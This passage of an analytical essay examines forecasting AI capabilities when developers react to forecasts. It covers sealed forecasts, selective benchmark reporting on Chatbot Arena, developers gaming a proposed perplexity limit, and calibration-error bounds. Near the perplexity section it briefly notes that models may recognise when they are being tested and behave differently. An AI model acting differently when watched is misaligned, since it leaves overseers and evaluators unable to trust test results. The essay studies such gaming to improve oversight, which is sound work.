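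*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives a weather example with almost the same numbers. It never rains after a forecast of 50.01% and always rains after 49.99%, so someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day. The regulator is better off in one respect, because an intervention followed by a quiet quarter may have worked, while carrying an umbrella on a dry day is wasted effort. The regulator's failures are the 50 quarters in which it saw a forecast of 49% and did nothing.

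Moving the cut-off would not remove the problem. If the regulator intervened whenever the forecast was 10% or higher, and the developer still held back only after an intervention, a smoothly calibrated forecaster would end up giving forecasts near 10%. The event would happen in about 10% of quarters, always after a forecast just under the cut-off. That frequency would mostly reflect the regulator's policy rather than what the models can do.

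The sealed record shows how often the developer crosses the threshold when nobody has told it the forecast, so good calibration on that record does not show that the same forecaster would be right after publication.

### Is sealing practical?

Vovk and Shafer describe randomisation as a way to keep Reality neutral. In one version of their game, the random draw is revealed only after the outcome, and they concede that this makes it awkward to think of the number as a forecast. In another, the draw is revealed before the outcome, and they assume that Reality will not use it maliciously. So publishing the forecast beforehand does no harm if the developer ignores it, and sealing it is for cases where the regulator cannot count on the developer to do so.

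People usually make AI forecasts to inform somebody, which limits how far the forecasts can be kept secret until developers have acted. The AI Futures Project publishes its dates partly to persuade governments to act, which it could not do if it kept them secret. If only a regulator sees the forecast, its decision still reveals to developers which forecast was drawn. And if developers supply the estimates themselves, as in the industry-wide view that the European taskforce discussed, the estimates cannot be hidden from them.

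A forecast is harder to keep secret over a long period. In the theory, the forecaster and the developer each make one choice, at the same moment. A real developer makes many choices about training, testing and release over a quarter, and a leak before the last of them may be enough to break the guarantee. Suppose one draw in five leaks, and the developer follows the blunt rule when it knows the number and tosses a coin when it does not. The event then happens after 60% of the 49% forecasts and 40% of the 51% forecasts, an error of 0.11. No other choice of numbers could bring the long-run error below 0.10.

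A regulator could shorten the period of secrecy by making the developer commit to a plan before the forecaster publishes. The developer would file its training plan, list of tests and intended release date. The forecast could still inform the decision on release. This works only to the extent that the plan binds the developer, but the plan should still allow changes for safety reasons.

A developer guessing the forecast is less of a threat to the guarantee than a leak, because the guarantee holds as long as the developer cannot tell 49% from 51%. This also means that sealing the forecast hides very little, since a developer that wants to avoid attention when the forecast is around 50% can do so without seeing the exact number.

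Gupta and Ramdas offer an alternative that needs no secrecy. The forecaster publishes a narrow interval, such as 49% to 51%, and the tester judges the forecast by the end closer to the outcome, which is 51% if the event happens and 49% if it doesn't. They prove that a deterministic forecaster can then be calibrated up to a small tolerance, with any further error shrinking like 1/T instead of 1/√T.

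In the regulator's case, suppose the forecaster alternates between 47–49% and 49–51%, and the regulator intervenes whenever the upper end is 50% or more. The developer crosses after the lower interval and holds back after the higher one, and the forecast counts as 49% both times. Over 100 rounds, the record shows 100 forecasts of 49% and 50 events, an error of 0.01. Yet the event happened every time the regulator did not intervene. Gupta and Ramdas argue that a narrow interval is almost as useful to a layperson as a single number. That is reasonable for most purposes, but not for someone whose decision threshold lies inside the interval.

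Hartline and colleagues try to repair the forecasts by adding random noise. If the original forecasts lie within an average distance ε of calibrated ones, the noisy forecasts can have an ordinary calibration error of about √ε, and no method of this kind can do better in general. In their weather example, noise of up to one percentage point either way would cut the error from 0.50 to about 0.01, because most of the noisy values near 50% would occur on both kinds of day. But the noise has to stay private, because a developer that reads the noisy number and applies the blunt rule to it can still keep the error at 0.5 or more.

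### Sharp and graded responses

The regulator can also replace its cut-off with a lottery, as Foster and Hart suggest for the umbrella, so that the chance of intervention rises from zero at a forecast of 45% to certainty at 55%. Suppose the developer sees the result and crosses only if there is no intervention. Between 45% and 55%, the response function is then

g(p) = 10 × (0.55 − p)

A forecast of 50% leads to an intervention half the time, and the event happens the other half. The forecaster can therefore announce 50% publicly every quarter and be calibrated in the ordinary sense, apart from chance variation. The outcome still depends on a random draw, but the regulator makes it instead of the forecaster, and the developer may see the result before acting.

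If the chance of intervention changes only within a narrow range of forecasts, the forecast must be very accurate. If the forecaster says 49%, the probability of the event rises to 60%, 11 percentage points above the forecast. If the chance of intervention instead rose evenly from zero at a forecast of 0% to certainty at a forecast of 100%, the 49% forecast would be off by only two points.

A graded response does not by itself make the developer safer. With the lottery between 45% and 55%, the event happens as often as it did under the cut-off. To reduce the number of crossings, the regulator has to intervene at lower forecasts. If the chance of intervention rose from zero at a forecast of 0% to certainty at a forecast of 20%, the only correct forecast would be about 17%, and the regulator would intervene in five out of every six quarters.

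Foster and Hart point out that choosing at random near the boundary also lets the decision-maker compare what happens with and without the action. A regulator that used a lottery at forecasts near 50% would find out whether its interventions prevent crossings. With a sharp cut-off, it couldn't tell if the quarters above the cut-off also differed in other ways. But the lottery would sometimes leave a possibly dangerous model alone.

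The regulator could avoid lotteries by scaling its response to the forecast. For example, it could require one day of outside testing for each percentage point. But the developer may have a threshold of its own. If it shelves any model that faces 50 days of testing or more, the response again jumps at a forecast of 50%, and no public forecast is right. Before relying on a scaled policy, the regulator would need to know whether the developer's reaction is gradual too.

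### Several developers at once

When several developers read the same forecast, whether a correct forecast exists can depend on how the question is worded. Suppose ten developers have limits of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and each crosses if and only if the forecast is below its limit. If the question is what share of the developers will cross, a forecast of 50% is exactly right, because five limits lie above it. If the question is whether at least one developer will cross, no public forecast is right, because any forecast below 95% makes a crossing certain and any other forecast prevents one. A regulator worried about a single dangerous model would probably care more about the second question.

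Developers may also react to forecasts of their rivals' behaviour. Foster and Hart study a repeated game in which all players see the same deterministic forecast of everybody's behaviour and each plays an approximate best reply to it. If the forecasts are calibrated under every continuous test and the replies change continuously with the forecasts, the players play close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every period. The forecasts are then close, period by period, to the actual probabilities with which the players choose their actions.

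Private forecasts give a weaker result. If each player responds as well as it can to its own randomised forecasts, calibrated in the ordinary sense, only the long-run average of play approaches a correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint behaviour in which no player gains by departing from its own part, given what it can infer from that part about the others. A single public forecast covering all developers therefore has an advantage over separate confidential ones for predicting a particular quarter.

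The theorem assumes that the game stays the same, which is doubtful for companies whose models and budgets change every year. It also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. If each of two developers races only when it expects the other to race, a forecast that both will race can come true, and so can a forecast that neither will.

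## What a reported result certifies when developers choose what to train for, test and report

A sealed forecast or a graded policy limits how a developer can react to the forecast, but the developer still produces the result that determines whether the forecast was right. In the quarterly case, an outcome of 1 means the developer reported a score above the threshold, but the regulator presumably cares about something else, such as whether the model can break into a network.

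### From the reported score to the capability

Let y be 1 if the developer reports a crossing, and let c be 1 if the model really has the dangerous capability. The guarantees all concern y:

1. Foster's tally and the K29 algorithm use past forecasts and past values of y. Neither uses c.
2. The proofs let Reality choose any sequence of y. They therefore also cover results that a developer obtained by training for the test or by running it carelessly.
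3. Suppose two developers report the same results every quarter. The first one's models have the capability exactly when it reports a crossing, while the second one's models have had it all along. A forecaster who sees only the reports must treat both developers alike.
4. The forecasts can therefore be calibrated for both developers' reports, but they cannot be right about both developers' models. No method that uses only reported results can guarantee calibration for c.

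Betting has the same limitation. Skeptic's tickets pay out on y, so Skeptic's capital shows whether the forecasts were right about the reports.

Among the occasions when the forecast was p,

frequency of c − p = (frequency of y − p) + (share of missed capabilities − share of false alarms)

A false alarm is a reported crossing by a model that lacks the capability. Calibration keeps the first bracket close to zero, but the second can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a crossing in each of 100 quarters, and the developer reports 30 crossings. Five of these are false alarms, because the developer had trained the model on questions very similar to those in the test. In 25 other quarters, the model had the capability but the tests missed it. The models therefore had the capability in 50 quarters, so the calibration error is zero for the reports and 0.2 for the capability.

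For some purposes y is enough. For example, if a law requires outside testing after every reported crossing, a company planning its budget only needs to forecast the reports. But a regulator worried about harm needs to know the size of the second bracket, and the forecasting record contains no information about it.

### When results go missing

In the forecasting game, Reality announces an outcome in every round, but a developer can withhold a result. If its decision to withhold depends on what the result is, the published record is misleading. In each row of the table, the event happens in 40 of 100 rounds.

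| Forecast | What the developer withholds | Published record | How the forecasts look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Nothing | 40 of 100 | Calibrated |
| 40% | Half of the non-events | 40 of 70 (57%) | 17 points too low |
| 57% | Half of the non-events | 40 of 70 (57%) | Calibrated |
| 40% | Half of the events | 20 of 80 (25%) | 15 points too high |

The two middle rows could describe a benchmark that attracts customers, where a developer would rather not publish failures. The last could describe a test for dangerous capabilities. If the developer publishes a share a of the events and a share b of the non-events, then

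published odds = true odds × a / b

More data does not help, because the distortion is the same after 10,000 rounds as after 100.

Returning Skeptic's stake whenever a result is missing does not solve the problem either. In the second row, a Skeptic who bets as if the true chance were 57% multiplies the capital by 1.43 after each published event and by 0.71 after each published non-event. After 100 rounds the capital is about 65, even though every forecast was correct. Ville's inequality fails because the stake is returned mainly in rounds that Skeptic would have lost, so each bet has an expected profit.

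A defensive forecaster can leave unpublished rounds out of its records and still keep its guarantee for the published ones. Its forecasts would then settle near 57%, which is correct for published results but 17 points too high for all results.

In an AI Digest survey, 421 people made forecasts about AI in 2025, and the research group Epoch AI helped analyse the results. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level of its models in a given area under its own safety framework. The median forecast for persuasion was 40%, but OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April, so that question never received an answer. The level rose in the other three areas, and the median forecasts for those had a Brier score of 0.26, where lower is better. Including persuasion would have made the score 0.28 if the level had risen and 0.23 if it had not. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25,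 so the forecasters would have done worse than that in the first case and better in the second. Nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that OpenAI removed the category because of the forecasts.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

The most detailed evidence of selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking now called Arena. Visitors enter a request, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores.

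*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing privately, the researchers also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. Besides Meta's 27 private versions, they found ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta's total rises to 43 if Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images is included.

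The researchers then tried the practice themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is right, but noise alone biases a score upward if a company can choose the highest of several. The intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. If the errors are independent, the best of two identical copies scores on average about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 17 and the best of 27 about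 22.

If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best also brings a real improvement. The paper simulates such differences but gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena's operators defended private testing on this ground, saying in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if it helps companies to build models that people prefer, "that's a positive thing". This defence is fair as long as the company releases the version it tested and Arena scores it again with new votes, which would remove the luck from the first score.

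According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's model Maverick rose to second place on a leaderboard in April 2025, possibly because the version tested there was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the public one.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy, last updated in April 2026, requires a provider to confirm in writing that the model it submits before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If the model is not public within two weeks or turns out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that it has publicly logged all changes to its scoring methods since July 2025. These rules address the Maverick problem, but a company could still follow them while testing twenty versions and releasing the one that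 scores best.

Training for the leaderboard is a separate problem, which publishing every score would not solve. *The Leaderboard Illusion* compared models trained on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely resembles the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the higher score correctly but been wrong to expect a much better model.

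### Forecasters who allowed for the developers' motives

Forecasters know that developers choose what to report, and some try to correct for it, but the AI Digest survey shows that this is hard. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking-competition tasks, the best score was 35% when the survey began. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave and suggested that the forecasts were too low mainly because some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend and many thought companies would hesitate to report high scores, since proof of hacking ability would attract scrutiny.

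By contrast, some forecasters expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, because companies train specifically for this benchmark. The median forecast was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI agrees that companies train for it and finds it slightly puzzling that scores did not end up closer to 90%.

So forecasters overestimated developers' reluctance in one case and perhaps their effort in the other. Two benchmarks are weak evidence, and Epoch AI offers its explanation for Cybench as a guess. But the results suggest that a forecaster cannot simply add a standard correction for the developer's motives, because a high hacking score can both worry a regulator and impress a customer.

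### Perplexity as a limit on model strength

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated a measure that developers might want to make look worse. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an article by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes comparing models from different companies by how well they predict text. A model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens,

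log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token given the text before it)

A lower log-perplexity is better. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call it the pretraining loss when they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which companies would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI also published its own figures for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a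 recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss has three drawbacks as a limit.

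First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
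| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much it misses for open-weight models. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

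Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the argument that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur.

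A company could use a milder version of the same trick. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the developer trains the model to give each of those tokens a probability of e^−100. This adds 100/1,000, or 0.1, to the log-perplexity, so a model that would have scored 0.65 scores about 0.75 and stays above a minimum of 0.70. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would easily notice this trick, but that subtler ones probably exist. It may also be unclear what counts as a trick, for instance if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once.

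Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If the log-probabilities for a passage add up to −90, a model that splits it into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, and one that splits it into 130 tokens has 0.69, although both predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim points out that this would make Anthropic's models, which use more tokens per word, seem closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

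Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions.

The objection about gaming is still a prediction, since OpenAI made its proposal only in November and neither Kaplan nor Larsen and colleagues report a company that has inflated its perplexity. The prediction is plausible because the proposal would change developers' motives. The past relation between loss and ability comes from a time when companies had every reason to make their loss as low as possible, so a forecaster who used it to predict a model's strength could be wrong as soon as the limit took effect. The same would apply to the capability index that Kaplan wants to track alongside the loss, since a company can also make a finished model do badly on a benchmark.

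Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would be good if a reasonable third party enforced it, because the companies could improve the standard over time.

A score can also mislead without any decision by the developer, because models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. A forecaster could then become well calibrated about test behaviour but learn little about how models behave in use.

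### Adapting to a test and adapting to a forecast

All this evidence concerns how developers respond to tests, rankings and possible limits. None of it shows a developer changing course in response to a published probability. The two kinds of adaptation cause different problems.

If a developer trains for a benchmark regardless of the forecast, the response function is flat. If the chance of a high score is 80% after every forecast, for example, a forecast of 80% is right. The score still exaggerates the model's ability, but better measurement would fix that. If the developer adapts to the forecast, the response function has a slope or a jump, and under the blunt rule no public forecast is right, even if the test is perfect.

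There is very little direct evidence that developers adapt to forecasts. Moore's Law is a precedent from another industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as the reason for their delays. The AI Digest survey shows how forecasters reason about developers, but not whether developers read the forecasts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes a little closer. The company expects its figures, such as how it divides its computing power, to change if companies agree to slow down, but that would be a response to an agreement, not to a forecast.

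To measure the effect of publication, the forecaster could toss a coin each quarter to decide whether to publish the forecast or seal it until the quarter was over. If crossings were equally common in both groups, publication would have made little difference on average. But with twenty quarters in each group and crossings in about half of them, the difference in their frequency has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the experiment would miss most effects smaller than about 30 points. It would also miss opposite effects that cancel out, such as high forecasts preventing crossings and low ones encouraging them.

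### What could close the gap

The easiest remedy is to fix the question in advance. It should specify the model version, the test, the number of attempts allowed, who decides the answer, and what happens if the developer drops the category, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, apply the same thinking to limits on computing power. They want a definition that still works if companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and they would rather count too much than too little.

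However, a fixed question can become useless. Companies have stopped reporting scores on MMLU, once a standard test of general knowledge, presumably because the scores had stopped improving. Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. A long-running forecast about MMLU would now lack results, but not because companies were hiding poor scores. The forecaster could prevent this by naming a successor test at the start.

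Held-out tasks, which developers do not see beforehand, stop a model from memorising the answers. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping such tasks under strict access controls and adding new ones regularly, since models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years. Held-out tasks protect less well against training for a type of task. Arena's visitors write new requests every day, yet training on data from earlier requests still doubled the win rate on a similar test. Keeping tasks secret also does not stop a company from making its score look worse. OpenAI measures perplexity on a held-out set, but the trick with the letter Z would work on any text that contains a Z.

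Outside testers can check what the developer did, but only if they have enough access. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors guard against gaming of perplexity by reading the training code and data, and perhaps by training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw confidential evidence. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted, so readers at least know that they cannot fully check the conclusions. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

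Testers may also depend financially on the companies they test. Arena's paid evaluation service, for example, had reached $100 million in annualised revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). A regulator would have reason to prefer a tester with another source of income, although this revenue doesn't show that Arena favours its customers. Private testers can also be hard to check because they hide some or all of how they test (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025).

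Outside testers can help a forecaster by retesting a random sample of the reported results, provided the developer cannot tell beforehand which ones they will choose. They can use the sample to estimate the share of all results that are wrong, and the frequency of the capability can differ from the frequency of reported crossings by no more than that share. If they retest 20 results and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of all results are wrong, so the two frequencies could still differ by up to about 14 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the retest itself detects the capability.

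To address missing results, *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. It also recommends capping private testing, for example at three versions per company at a time. Both measures would limit the advantage of testing many versions.

A regulator could go further and count a missing result as a crossing. Suppose 40 of 100 quarters have crossings and the developer hides 20 of them. The rule counts those 20 as crossings, so the frequency is 40% again. It also gives the developer a reason to publish results from quarters without a crossing. Because the event is now "the developer reports a crossing or reports nothing", every round has an outcome, and the betting test works again. The rule needs exceptions for quarters with no new model to test. If ten quarters without a crossing lacked a result for that reason, the frequency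 would rise to 50%. Somebody other than the developer would have to decide which exceptions to allow, preferably before learning the forecast.

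## How many resolved forecasts are needed, and what the AI record shows

Even if developers reported every result honestly, a regulator would need many results before it could learn much from a forecaster's record. The theory gives fairly definite figures for how many. So far, the best-known surveys of AI forecasts have produced a few dozen results.

### How fast the guaranteed error shrinks

Theorists usually bound the total calibration error, which is the calibration error multiplied by the number of forecasts T. Foster and Vohra's approach keeps this total to at most a constant times T^(2/3). The calibration error itself then shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), the same rate as in Hart's bound of 1/N after N³ rounds.

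For more than two decades, nobody knew whether a forecaster could improve on the exponent 2/3. In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan and colleagues (2024) proved that a slightly smaller exponent is possible but did not give its value. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit figure, 0.662942288.

Both proofs turn calibration into a game on a row of cells, each of which stands for a possible forecast. In each round, one player points to an empty cell. The other player may remove minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to its right, and then must put a plus or minus in it. A plus means that events given this forecast have happened more often than it predicted, and a minus means less often. Removing a sign represents a repair the forecaster can make. For example, if the next event has a 30% chance and events given a 40% forecast have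 happened too often, the forecaster can announce 40% now to reduce the excess. The signs left at the end stand for errors the forecaster could not repair, so a strategy that leaves fewer signs gives a smaller calibration error.

The proofs, like Hart's, first assume that the forecaster knows each probability, then use the minimax theorem to remove that assumption. This doesn't produce a practical method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives one that a computer can run efficiently.

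Reality can force a total error of order √T on even the best forecaster by tossing a fair coin every round. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the exponent from 0.5 to 0.528 in 2021. Dagan and colleagues raised it to 0.54389, a bound that holds even if Reality fixes all outcomes in advance. The best possible exponent for ordinary calibration is therefore between 0.544 and 0.663. For smooth calibration, it is exactly 0.5.

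| Kind of calibration | Total error grows like | Forecasts needed to halve the error | Forecasts needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, classical guarantee | T^0.667 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| Ordinary, best guarantee so far | T^0.663 | 7.8 times | 930 times |
| Ordinary, the least Reality can force | T^0.544 | 4.6 times | 160 times |
| Smooth | T^0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |

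The recent improvement matters more to mathematicians than to regulators, because if the constants were equal, it would lower the guaranteed error by only about 3% after 10,000 forecasts. A regulator gains more by tolerating small errors. Gupta and Ramdas show that if the tester fixes a tolerance in advance, such as 0.05, and counts only the error above it, the counted error shrinks like 1/√T. They also prove that no method can beat this rate in general when the forecaster gives a single number.

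The figure for smooth calibration was in doubt until November 2026. A forecaster can offset the effect of coin tosses, so they do not settle it. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) describes a forecaster who says slightly more than 50% whenever there have been more events than forecast, and slightly less whenever there have been fewer. Past errors then tend to cancel, and a refined version of this method keeps the total error to the order of (log T)^1.5. The adversary that Ji and Gu constructed works against this method. In a game of 100 rounds, each event in excess of the forecasts raises the chance of the next event by 7.5 percentage points. Once the gap between events and forecasts exceeds about 3.3 in either direction, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end, so the gap cannot close.

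### What 38 forecasts can guarantee

These rates leave out the constants, so they do not say how large the error may be after a given number of forecasts. The K29 algorithm of Vovk and colleagues comes with an explicit figure. Suppose the regulator chooses 20 continuous tests in advance, and test j gives each forecast p a weight c(j, p) between −1 and 1. Forecaster runs K29 with the kernel

k(p, q) = Σ c(j, p) × c(j, q)

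where the sum runs over the 20 tests. Let A(j) be the total of the weighted errors on test j. The identity for a single test of the average error then becomes

Σ A(j)² = Σ k(p(t), p(t)) × (y(t) − p(t))² + 2 × Skeptic's gain

The kernel never exceeds 20 and Skeptic's gain never exceeds zero, so the right-hand side is at most 20T. No single A(j) can therefore be larger than √(20T), and the average error on each test is at most

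√(20/T)

The table compares this with three other guarantees. K29* is Vovk's variant with half the limit. Distance to calibration is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make the record perfectly calibrated. If 50 forecasts of 49% each precede an event and 50 forecasts of 51% each precede a non-event, changing them all to 50% is enough, so the distance is only 0.01. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2024) gives a simple deterministic method with the guarantee named in its title. The last column is Hart's bound on the expected error of a forecaster who hides each draw.

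| Resolved forecasts | K29, each of 20 tests | K29*, same tests | Distance to calibration | Ordinary calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 8,000 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Always forecasting 50% keeps the average error at or below 0.5 on any of the 20 tests, so a limit of 0.73 is uninformative. Lowering the limit to 0.05 takes 8,000 forecasts, or 2,000 years of quarterly forecasts. A forecaster facing a less hostile Reality will usually do better than these worst-case limits, but that isn't guaranteed.

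A regulator who only wants to check an existing record needs fewer results. If each forecast was the right probability when it was made, and each outcome was known before the next forecast, the average error over 38 forecasts has a standard deviation of at most 0.08. The regulator could therefore detect forecasts that were too low by an average of 20 percentage points. But ordinary calibration requires a separate check at each forecast level. If the 38 forecasts are spread evenly over five levels, each level has about eight results, and its average error has a standard deviation of up to 0.18.

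Calibration on one subject within a larger record is even harder to achieve. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) discusses methods that keep a forecaster calibrated within many groups of cases at once. Over T forecasts, their total error is close to T^(2/3) and rises only slowly with the number of groups. But the bound for each group is based on the length of the whole record, so if AI questions make up a tenth of the record, the average error on them can be ten times the average for the whole record.

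Long forecasting records exist for other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, so good overall calibration does not guarantee good calibration on AI.

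### The AI 2025 survey

The survey that AI Digest ran for 2025 had plenty of forecasters but few questions. According to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, it was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and its 421 respondents could skip any question. Apart from the four questions about OpenAI's risk levels, respondents had to name a number for the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the results:

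| Question | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
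| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the forecasts as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. "About right" fits RE-Bench and FrontierMath very well, but overstates the accuracy on OSWorld and does not fit Cybench, where many respondents had expected companies to hold back high scores.

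Median forecasts are calibrated if results exceed them half the time. Here the result exceeded the median on five of seven questions. Seven tosses of a fair coin give at least five heads 23% of the time, so this record is compatible both with perfectly calibrated medians and with medians that are far too low.

The survey also shows how quickly a developer's announcement can make forecasts out of date. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the survey's organisers estimated the model's FrontierMath score at 24%. This was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who responded before the announcement. The overall median of 40% therefore combines forecasts from people who knew about o3 and people who did not.

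Only the four questions about OpenAI's risk levels asked for a probability, and their Brier score depends heavily on whether the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is counted. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked those risks, but Epoch AI's final account counts it as a "yes". The median forecast had been 30%. Leaving the question out would improve the score from 0.26 to 0.14, which looks fairly good.

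### The Forecasting Research Institute's 38 questions

The longest record that includes AI questions comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate forecasting. Of the 172 questions, 38 have resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews them. Many of the 38 were about energy, weapons and subjects other than AI.

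The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in AI. Language models did much better than either group expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given these four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000.

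Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts look far better on the four AI outcomes alone, where the product of their probabilities is about 65 times the superforecasters'. The full record does not support the conclusion that subject knowledge beats general forecasting skill, though those four questions alone would suggest it.

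### Betting on the four AI outcomes

The four AI outcomes also look like a triumph for Skeptic. Suppose Skeptic starts with 1, stakes half the available capital on each outcome at the forecast price, and keeps the other half. If the price is p and the event happens, the capital changes by a factor of

0.5 + 0.5/p

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Skeptic's capital after | Experts' probability | Skeptic's capital after |
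|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 5.9 | 21.4% | 2.8 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 44 | 25% | 7.1 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 131 | 43.5% | 11.7 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | about 2,900 | 8.6% | 74 |

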